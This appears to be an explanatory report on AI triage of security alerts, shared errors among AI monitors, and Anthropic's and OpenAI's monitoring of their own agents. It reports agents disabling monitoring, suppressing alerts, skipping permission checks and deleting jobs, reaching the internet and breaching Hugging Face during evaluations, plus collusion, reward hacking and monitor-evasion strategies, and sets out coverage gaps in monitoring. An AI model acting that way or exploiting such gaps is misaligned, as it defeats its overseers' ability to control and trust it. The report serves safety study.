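The simplest of the five standard designs did best, although it still missed 40% of the attack alerts. The agents' records suggest two reasons for the misses. One is that the agents often treated an unsuccessful search as evidence that there was no attack. The agent that used each result to choose its next search dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when at least one returned a record. Some attacks may have left fewer traces, which would make them harder to judge anyway. But an empty result can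 also mean that the agent looked in the wrong place, and none of the five designs checked for that.

Agents were also poor at reviewing their own work. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong, while the other corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In the first design, the agent made most of its changes without any new evidence. A triage filter that has a model review its own verdicts may therefore add cost and errors.

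All five designs missed the same 26 of the 225 alerts. With the same individual miss rates but independent errors, they would have all missed about nine. But each of the other 199 alerts was caught by at least one design, so combining the five would have caught far more than the best did alone.

AIDA splits triage among several agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a verdict, and another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A third then decides, and may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence of a harmless cause or the search was thorough enough to justify closing the alert. AIDA missed 3% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

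AIDA's advantage in catching attacks seems to come mainly from how the first agent investigates, not from the debate between agents. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught 50, as many as the full system. The other two agents reduced its false alarms from five to one but used more than five times as much text. In the main test, the final agent overruled the first 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the first agent would have escalated. Tsegai and colleagues had also refined AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording.

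The recording was easier to triage than an ordinary day in a SOC. Two rules about web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have beaten AIDA by escalating every alert from those two rules, which would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms. Only five attack alerts involved the less common methods, and AIDA missed four of them. Five is too few to estimate a rate, but the misses show that the average depends heavily on the most common kind of attack.

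Attack alerts also made up 18% of the test, far more than in practice. If AIDA kept its 1.2% false-alarm rate on the supercomputing center's 13,764 daily alerts, it would wrongly escalate about 160 a day. Real attacks would add about two escalations a day on average, so precision would fall from 95% to about 1%. Reviewing the escalations at nine to 18 minutes each would occupy three to six people full-time. They would still have far fewer alerts to review than the original 13,764, and the triage would cost about $1,500 a day at the reported 11 cents per alert.

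AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a second recording, in which 6% of alerts belonged to an attack. It missed the other because the first agent searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found nothing except the original alert. The second and third agents had the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the first.

### How much the workflow matters

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) compared the same models with and without an investigation workflow. The researchers invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of logs from a web server, taken either during an attack or during a quiet period. Without the workflow, a model received the alert and a short overview of the network alerts. With it, the model first chose searches from a prepared list, and separate calls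 to the model then summarised the results and gave a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Each of four small models judged each set of logs 100 times.

The models called the attack malicious in 81% to 100% of runs with the workflow, about 93% on average, and in none without it. That gap exaggerates the danger of the simpler method, because "uncertain" was often a sensible answer to so little information. For a triage filter, the more important figure is how often it would have closed a real attack as benign.

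| Model | Attack called benign, without workflow | Attack called benign, with workflow | Quiet logs called benign, with workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 0% | 89% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 4% | 52% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 3% | 85% |

If analysts had reviewed every uncertain alert, the workflow would have cut misses from an average of 34% to under 2%. Nearly all of that gain came from two models. Gemma had called every alert benign, and GPT-5-mini never closed any. GPT-5-mini therefore missed nothing, but it would have saved the analysts no work.

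These percentages measure how consistently a model judged a single attack, so they don't measure how many attacks it could recognise. The attack was also obvious, with 286 failed logins to one account. Eilertsen and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and call for tests on real alerts and a wider range of attacks.

A larger benchmark shows that a filter can seem better at one kind of case because it escalates those cases more readily. The agent in *SIR-Bench* (2026) missed 14 of 475 real incidents and wrongly escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases. For password guessing, it caught 99% of real incidents but wrongly escalated 39% of harmless cases. For faulty configuration, the figures were 94% and 17%. If the normal curves from signal detection theory apply, its d′ was about 2.7 for password guessing and 2.5 for faulty configuration. This means it could tell real incidents from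 harmless cases almost equally well in both groups, and most of the difference in detection came from a lower threshold for escalating password-guessing cases.

### Analysts who work with AI help

Many SOCs prefer giving analysts an AI assistant to letting AI close alerts on its own. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant for the university SOC where they had worked. It gathers the logs, looks up addresses and drafts a report with a verdict, which the analyst reviews. The researchers processed eight real tickets both by hand and with the assistant, and seven took less time with the assistant. They reported an average time reduction of about 40%, while the total time in their table fell by 36%.

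The order of the two attempts made a large difference. When the researchers worked by hand first, the assisted attempt took 56% less time, but they already knew the ticket by then. When they used the assistant first, the assisted attempt took only 4% less time than the later one by hand. Comparing only first attempts gives a fairer estimate of about 37% less time, although the tickets were different. The researchers had also built the tool themselves, and they did not report how often its verdicts were right.

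An attentive analyst can help the assistant correct its mistakes. In one case, an alert warned of a disguised database attack using the REVERSE command. The assistant relied on the alert's wording and the outside address's bad reputation, declared the traffic malicious and recommended isolating the server. When the analyst told it to look at the traffic itself, it found a request for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in the file name and changed its verdict.

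That mistake was a false alarm with a drastic recommendation, which gives an analyst a strong reason to check. A report that wrongly labeled an attack harmless would recommend no action, and a busy analyst could close the ticket without checking. The time savings could then partly come from skipped checks.

Two studies suggest that security analysts are cautious about handing decisions to language models. *Non-Disruptive Disruption* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a ten-month study of 45 analysts, who used GPT-4 mainly to interpret commands and data and seldom to make final decisions. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines 892 Reddit posts about language models in security work. Posters most often described using the models for decision support and rarely let them handle an incident from start to finish. Many said the models saved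 time, but they also complained about unreliable answers and the effort of checking them.

These posts are weak evidence about over-trust. Nath and colleagues could not verify who the posters were, and people who accept an AI verdict without thinking are unlikely to write about it. Posters who say that a tool makes mistakes may also fail to catch them, just as the students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions from an aid they knew was fallible.

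There are signs that analysts trust their tools both too much and too little. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts flooded with worthless alerts start to skim by severity score and rely too heavily on the scores their tools assign, which leaves openings for a skilled attacker. But Hahn and colleagues cite a case in which analysts barely used a tool that explained its AI verdicts, and the tool did not make them more accurate. The newer systems have not yet been tested in this way. Tsegai and colleagues have not studied how analysts would use AIDA's record of its investigation or how often they would overrule it, and Banstola and colleagues still plan to try their assistant with the SOC's own analysts.

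## Tests of whether AI monitors share the errors of the systems they watch

The AI designs that triaged security alerts missed the same cases more often than chance would explain. AI developers run the same risk when they use one language model to watch another, or a second monitor to back up the first. An extra model helps only to the extent that it makes errors on different cases.

Suppose two monitors each miss ten of 100 harmful sessions, and a flag from either is enough for escalation. Only one session escapes both if their errors are independent, but all ten do if their errors coincide. When both have the same miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses,

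share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.5 lets 5.5% of harmful sessions through.

A monitor can also share the agent's errors, even when neither model is hiding anything. If an agent deletes running jobs because it misreads a log, a monitor that misreads the log in the same way will not flag the deletion.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Accurate models agree a lot simply because they are usually right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them even if their errors were unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

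k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agree on 91% of questions, k is 0.5. The researchers' version, CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend.

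*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) accounted for accuracy by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a test with more options per question, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed on more errors, but accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

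Part of the overlap in models' errors comes from the questions, not from similarities in how companies build the models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even models built differently would agree more often than random choice predicts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it looked attractive. Developers still face a risk from this kind of overlap, because approving a harmful action that has a plausible excuse is also a tempting wrong answer, and most monitors may make the same mistake at once.

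Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for monitors that output only "harmful" or "harmless", because two such monitors always give the same answer when both are wrong. The relevant measure for them is how often both are wrong about the same session. Two 2026 studies measured this more directly, but on judging tasks rather than agent transcripts.

### How much another AI opinion adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

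effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

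Using models from different companies did very little to reduce shared errors. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same family, compared with 0.39 for other pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports stronger overlap in errors among newer models. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Pairs of a frontier model (one of the most capable commercial models) and a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, had an error correlation of only 0.07.

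The table applies these correlations to the two monitors that each miss ten of 100 harmful sessions.

| Pair of monitors | Error correlation | Harmful sessions both miss, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1 |
| One frontier and one open-weight model | 0.07 | 1.6 |
| Average pair among the nine judges | 0.39 | 4.5 |
| Average pair of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 6.0 |
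| Identical errors | 1 | 10 |

On these figures, a second frontier monitor would catch four of the ten sessions that the first missed. That is a useful gain, but less than half of what we would expect if the two monitors' errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on combining models in which the gain in reliability was also less than half of what independence would predict. The paper recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a developer updates a model.

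How the developer combines the monitors' verdicts also affects how many errors are caught. In the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote discards a correct answer if only one model gives it. Letting any monitor escalate an alert keeps detections that only one monitor makes, but it also lets through every monitor's false alarms.

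Adding more AI judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of how a model behaved tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning might rely on its account of itself in the same way, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the account is true. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about safety research done by AI in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Ten reassuring papers that rest on one shared assumption can justify far less confidence than ten independent papers would.

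### Leniency towards similar models

When a judge model makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging, it marks those mistakes as correct. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

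Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the smaller Qwen model did worse than the Llama model on a multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84 across the judges. After controlling for the models' accuracy, they found correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They can't show that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse.

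Many studies have reported that models favour their own writing, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that they also favour closely related models. The preference for their own writing now appears much smaller than it first did. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four of the studies with a new control. On questions where a judge model had given the worse of two answers, they measured how often it preferred its own answer, then replaced that answer with another model's inferior one and measured again. If the judge chose the inferior answer just as often, its mistake came from difficulty with the question rather than self-preference.

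Confusion of this kind accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer 36% of the time and other models' wrong answers equally often. GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than other models' inferior ones. Some real bias remained, especially in larger models. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong exam answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

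Even with the correction, a monitor that approves a harmful action because it can't judge the action properly has still missed it. But the correction changes the remedy, since replacing the monitor with an equally capable model from another company would do little to reduce confusion.

A larger effect appears when a model judges an action in the same conversation where it took that action. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks. In one coding test, models that saw a patch in a fresh conversation separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99. The area fell to 0.89 when models wrote a patch and rated it in the same response. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, that drop would cut detection of broken patches from 83% to 28% at a false-alarm rate of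 1%. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch if they had just written it.

Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, so the cause seems to be the patch's position in the conversation. Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. An ordinary test would have missed the problem, because models rated other models' patches accurately even in the format that made them lenient about their own. A simple remedy is to give the monitor the transcript in a new conversation, though developers may be tempted to continue the agent's own conversation because that is cheaper. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and don't know how large the effect would be in long sessions.

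### Whether the newest model should be the monitor

OpenAI has used its most capable models to monitor its internal coding agents. When the company described its use of GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor, a critic objected in an online discussion that the latest AI would be watching itself. The critic argued that if the model began to scheme, it might decide not to report its own misconduct.

Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion. But Williams thought using the most powerful models as the main monitors made sense for now, partly because the misconduct OpenAI mostly saw was an obsession with completing the task. Such an agent has no obvious reason to protect another copy of itself. Williams added that several monitors, including older models, read every session. Another participant warned that small, cheap models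 might inherit misalignment from the larger models that developers use to train them.

The measurements of error overlap support using strong monitors, even though weak ones err more independently. The open-weight models in the comparison by Hossain and colleagues were right only 66% of the time. A monitor that correctly classified 66% of both harmful and harmless sessions would have a d′ of 0.8, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% it would catch about 7% of harmful sessions. Adding it to a monitor that misses 10% of harmful sessions would reduce the misses only to about 9.3%, even if the two monitors' errors were independent. An older frontier model would do much better, so it would be a more useful second monitor than a small model.

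These studies can't settle the critic's main point, though, because they measured honest mistakes. Two models that make unrelated mistakes could still share a motive to conceal something. Using an older model as the monitor offers some protection if the newest model has developed a goal that its predecessors lacked, but the older model may fail to follow what a more capable agent is doing. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which Claude Opus 4.6 monitors the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

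### Anthropic's case against collusion

A monitor would be colluding if it recognised harmful behaviour and deliberately let it pass. Anthropic used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview during its development, so it considered whether the models might have cooperated to hide misconduct, and judged this unlikely.

Its main evidence comes from researchers who spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and from an automated test of the model's behaviour. They found few important misses by the AI scorers and no sign of deliberate tampering. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by text search or in other ways that did not depend on the scorers' verdicts. These transcripts are the most informative, because a colluding scorer would keep bad cases out of any sample based on its scores. But tens of hours cover few transcripts, and even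 300 random ones with no sign of collusion would be compatible with a collusion rate of up to 1%.

Anthropic also ran a small number of scenarios in which a misaligned monitor might want to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. Anthropic says that an AI model wrote the scenarios, that they were probably not very realistic, and that Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. The test therefore relied largely on a Claude model to detect collusion among Claude models. Anthropic also examined some of the monitors' written reasoning and believes that the monitors disclosed what they noticed.

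Khullar and colleagues point out that models in the self-attribution experiments went easy on themselves without any sign of a hidden plan. A monitor's leniency is therefore not proof of scheming, and failures that look like collusion can still occur when scheming has been ruled out.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor that reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes to represent the text it is processing, might have less correlated errors. Researchers can train a simple classifier on these numbers to recognise patterns that accompany bad behaviour. The classifier could catch an agent whose innocent-looking written reasoning would fool a monitor that reads only the transcript.

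Early results vary across model families. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studied models from three families after training that encouraged them to exploit flaws in how their work was scored. The researchers then ran the models as agents in a simulated environment. Monitoring internal activity alone was not sufficient in every family. The results were clearest for Qwen models and weakest for Falcon models, so developers can't assume that a method that works on one model will work on another.

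Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In a December 2026 update on its interpretability team's priorities, Jack Lindsey wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If another language model reads the translation, it may reintroduce some of the errors that transcript monitors share.

A tool that isn't good enough to work alone can still be a good second monitor. If it caught only half of all harmful sessions, but its errors were independent of the transcript monitor's, adding it would cut the share of harmful sessions missed from 10% to 5%. That is slightly better than adding a second frontier monitor that catches 90% of harmful sessions but whose errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first monitor's.

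## What AI developers report about their own monitoring

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from the pipelines that monitor their own agents. Each company chose what to disclose, and the two measure different things, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. They are still the best evidence of how these pipelines perform in daily use. The companies' accounts of incidents are often more informative than their test results.

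### How Anthropic's monitors did in tests

In its April 2026 update, Anthropic reported that its output-only monitor, which doesn't receive the prompts, flagged 96% of transcripts from a sabotage benchmark, even though the company had selected the stealthiest transcripts. The monitor flagged only 72% of a set of invented reasoning samples, partly because it sometimes didn't flag cases where the agent considered a harmful action and then decided against it. It flagged 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic.

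The monitor that also reads prompts used to give its verdict immediately, but Anthropic later had it reason in writing first. On 69 runs in which Mythos Preview had completed a hidden harmful task, the monitor's detection rate rose from 70% to 93%. The share of ordinary traffic it flagged also rose, from 0.3% to 1%, so some of the improvement came from flagging more. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width and nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless, the old version would have caught about 83% of the harmful runs with a threshold loose enough to flag 1% of ordinary traffic. On those assumptions, a little over half of the gain came from the looser threshold and the rest from distinguishing harmful from harmless activity more accurately. On seven real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, the new version caught five and the old one six, though a difference of one transcript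 means very little.

These tests mostly used harmful behaviour that somebody had already thought of. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get harmful transcripts past the monitors. The new version held up against about three-quarters of the medium-effort strategies but caught almost nothing when the tester used the best one. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit such weaknesses without being told about them. The company also acknowledges that its defences rely significantly on obscurity, so the high detection rates in its tests may not hold for an agent that has learned how the monitors work.

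### Five planted transcripts

Anthropic has published much less about its triage filter. It planted five transcripts in one day's traffic, taken from an internal exercise in which people had imitated a misbehaving agent. The filter and the AI summariser that followed it surfaced four of the five, and the filter removed 95% of the flags it received. The triage filter in the earlier worked example had the same two rates, but with only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 28% to 99%. If the monitor had flagged 90 harmful sessions, such a filter might pass on as few as 25 of them, or nearly all.

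This estimate may not apply to the current filters, because Anthropic regularly changes them without checking whether the new ones drop more harmful cases. Anthropic also ran the test only on flags from the monitor that reads prompts, not on those from the output-only monitor. The planted transcripts imitated deliberate misconduct, so the test didn't cover accidents like the two mass deletions, which the filter dropped.

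The pipeline is still useful, because it surfaced several of the most dangerous actions Mythos Preview took in real use and several cases of dishonesty that nobody had found in any other way.

By August 2026, there were about 100,000 flags a week. If the filter still removed 95% of them, about 5,000 would remain, and the AI summariser would have to cut those a hundredfold to the 50 or so that people would read. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated either the summarising or the human review. The planted test doesn't make up for this, because it counted a transcript as a success once it surfaced, whether or not a researcher would have recognised the problem.

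### Whether one catch is enough

Anthropic doesn't need the pipeline to catch everything. It argues that a misaligned model would probably misbehave more than once, so monitoring would be likely to produce evidence of at least one attempt, and staff would then investigate. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to do harm and takes each one independently with probability p. The chance that it acts exactly once is

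P(exactly one attempt) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The chance of exactly one attempt is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. So even a model that acted at that rate would have about a 63% chance of never acting or acting at least twice.

But the 63% includes a 37% chance that the model never acts. If the expected number of attempts is 1, a model that has acted at least once has a 58% chance of having acted only once. For a more cautious model, with 0.1 expected attempts, this rises to 95%. The argument is therefore fairly reassuring about models that misbehave often, but much less reassuring about rare harm. Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to tune its rate so precisely, which is true, but a model can misbehave very rarely without any tuning.

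Repeated attempts are also easier to catch only if the monitor has a separate chance of detecting each one. If every attempt falls into the same blind spot, the monitor is no more likely to catch any of ten attempts than it is to catch one. An attempt that disables the monitor, or changes how later models behave, may leave no second chance.

### What the monitors never read

The detection rates above apply only to transcripts that a monitor reads. The table shows the August risk report's figures for how much internal traffic Anthropic's monitors covered, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by ai.rud.is.

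| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions in the most common coding-agent software | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
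| All other traffic | Prompts and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A 25% sample covers more than 25% of an agent's actions because the prompt for each action usually contains the session so far, so a monitor that samples a later step can also see the earlier ones. If Anthropic samples each step independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of seeing a harmful action that is followed by nine others, but only a 25% chance of seeing a final action. With a 0.2% sample, the chance of seeing the action followed by nine others is 2%. In practice, roughly half of the text from common agent software reached the monitor that reads prompts, according to ai.rud.is.

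The table does not cover some agents. In one case, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. The company now has controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks. But when it published the report, its monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

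Agents can create such gaps themselves: OpenAI has disclosed cases in which its agents suppressed alerts or disabled monitoring.

A gap in monitoring can also be mistaken for an absence of problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting switched off both the software that blocks dangerous biology requests and the log of what it would have flagged, so traffic from outside contractors produced no flags for 11 months. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. The software looks for misuse by people rather than misconduct by agents.

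The largest gap was in evaluations, the tests developers use to measure what a model can do. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its monitoring and containment work had overlooked them. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. In July, the company had found three incidents in which models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The Office of Rep. Casar in the US Congress objected in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months.

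Anthropic's first search of past transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, about seven months after it happened. The company scanned 481 million transcripts only after that, and found the same four incidents. The scan looked for signs of internet access, so it suited this kind of incident but would not have found a model that did harm inside its test environment.

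Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its most capable models, so the table probably understates current coverage.

### OpenAI's five months of monitoring

OpenAI's monitor reads whole sessions, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of their end. It gives each suspicious case a category and a severity. By March 2026, after five months and tens of millions of sessions, it had raised roughly 1,000 moderate alerts. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that no real session had reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. The monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

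A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which people can read, and is close to the 50 a week that Anthropic's researchers read. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it would also make sense if both companies adjust their pipelines to the time their reviewers have. Because the queue is so short, OpenAI probably misses few cases by leaving alerts unread. The risk is that a harmful session gets too low a severity score to join the queue.

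The lack of top-level alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor would catch a scheming session. If it would catch 90% of them, even two scheming sessions would have had a 99% chance of raising at least one alert, so zero alerts would be strong evidence that there were almost no such sessions. But if it would catch only 5%, there could have been as many as 58 such sessions and still a one-in-20 chance of no alert.

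OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees separately reported. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about how many cases the monitor missed, because employees and the monitor may notice the same things. Suppose there were 1,000 harmful sessions, 200 of them blatant and 800 subtle. The monitor flags all the blatant ones and a quarter of the subtle ones. Employees report 50 sessions, all blatant. The monitor has flagged every session they reported but missed 600 of the 1,000. The share of employee reports that the monitor flagged would be a good estimate of its detection rate only if employees were as likely to report a subtle case as a blatant one, and an agent that conceals its actions hides them from employees too.

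The number of reports also matters. If employees had made 20 reports and the monitor had flagged every case they reported, its miss rate could still be as high as 14%, even for the kind of case employees notice.

OpenAI doesn't present the match as a detection rate, and it acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure what the monitor misses in ordinary traffic. In a separate test, agents tried to sabotage code changes and the monitor caught every attempt, but the company notes that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

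The monitor found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. One of them led OpenAI to rewrite instructions that had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

### How much activity people review

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimated in November 2026 that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. For OpenAI, they appear to have divided the 1,000 or so alerts by the tens of millions of sessions, taking that phrase to mean between 10 million and 100 million:

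1,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.01%

1,000 / 100,000,000 = 0.001%

Anthropic does not publish its total number of transcripts, so they worked it out from the flags. The company's monitors flag one to two transcripts in every 1,000, and about 100,000 a week. The weekly total is therefore between 50 million and 100 million transcripts, of which people read about 50:

50 / 50,000,000 = 0.0001%

50 / 100,000,000 = 0.00005%

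The calculation combines figures from different reports. The rate of one to two per 1,000 comes from an Anthropic publication about the pace of AI development and covers only the company's most-used internal platform. The 50 comes from Anthropic's August risk report. The rate is much lower than the 1% of traffic that the monitor flagged in April, perhaps because the company was counting something different. Even at a rate of 1%, the weekly total would be 10 million and people would read 0.0005% of it, which is still far below 0.01%.

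The small share of transcripts that people read can't be used to work out how many harmful ones they miss. If nearly all activity is harmless, people should read very little of it, and a perfect filter would make a tiny sample sufficient, though how tiny depends on the base rate. If one in a million of Anthropic's transcripts were harmful, there would be 50 to 100 a week, and a perfect filter could put at least half of them in front of a researcher. At one in 10,000, the base rate in the worked example, there would be 5,000 to 10,000 a week, and 50 readings would cover at most 1% of them, even with a perfect filter. Most would probably be minor blunders that nobody needs to read one by one. A summary can also describe hundreds of similar cases at once, so comparing readings with harmful transcripts understates how well the company covers common problems it already knows about.

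The estimate also leaves out people who see agents' work for other reasons. Anthropic says that its staff know the mistakes Mythos Preview often makes and usually review its work. They probably catch many blunders that the pipeline drops, such as weak code or exaggerated results. Their review is less dependable for catching sabotage, because they are checking whether the work is good enough to use, not whether the agent is hiding something.

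### Letting an AI approve actions in advance

OpenAI's auto-review goes furthest in removing people from routine decisions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. The AI reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reads. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, it reduced the interruptions from 720 to three.

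The developers argue that approval fatigue leads users to approve requests without much thought or to switch the safeguard off, and that an AI reviewer that rarely interrupts should make both less likely. In tests on invented cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of risky actions by an overeager agent, such as irreversible deletions or changes that weakened security. When outsiders' hidden instructions had misled the agent, the reviewer refused about 90% of the resulting actions, and 99.3% of those in the most serious categories.

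People may miss far more dangerous commands than an AI reviewer would. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, people let through 86% of dangerous commands, about nine times the share for an AI reviewer that missed 10%. The two companies tested different commands, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the gap is wide enough to strongly support the argument from fatigue.

The factor of 200 and the 99% measure convenience, since a reviewer that approved almost everything would also interrupt very rarely. Only the tests on dangerous actions provide evidence about safety. Trębacz and colleagues measured the 99% on requests that users had already approved, so it shows how often the AI agrees with those users. But their own argument treats these users' approvals as unreliable, so some of the AI's refusals may have been correct, and some of its approvals may have repeated a user's mistake.

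Users also cannot correct a wrong approval, because they see only requests that the AI refused and for which Codex found no safer route. Refusals have a weakness too, because they prompt the agent to try something else. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals, but Pistillo and colleagues warn that agents can keep looking for workarounds at machine speed when a monitor blocks only single actions. For this reason, OpenAI ends a session after repeated refusals.

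Neither side's evidence shows how many interruptions would be best. Evidence that three are better than 720 doesn't show that three are better than 30. With 30, a user could also judge the approved requests the AI was least certain about, and might still be alert enough to judge them well.

### Alerts that people received

In several disclosed failures, somebody had already received a warning. One was the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool alerted on-call staff, who traced the activity to agents using the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before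 Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal software server. Security staff rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the message board the agents had built, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board. By 8 July the agents had built another board, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after another alert.

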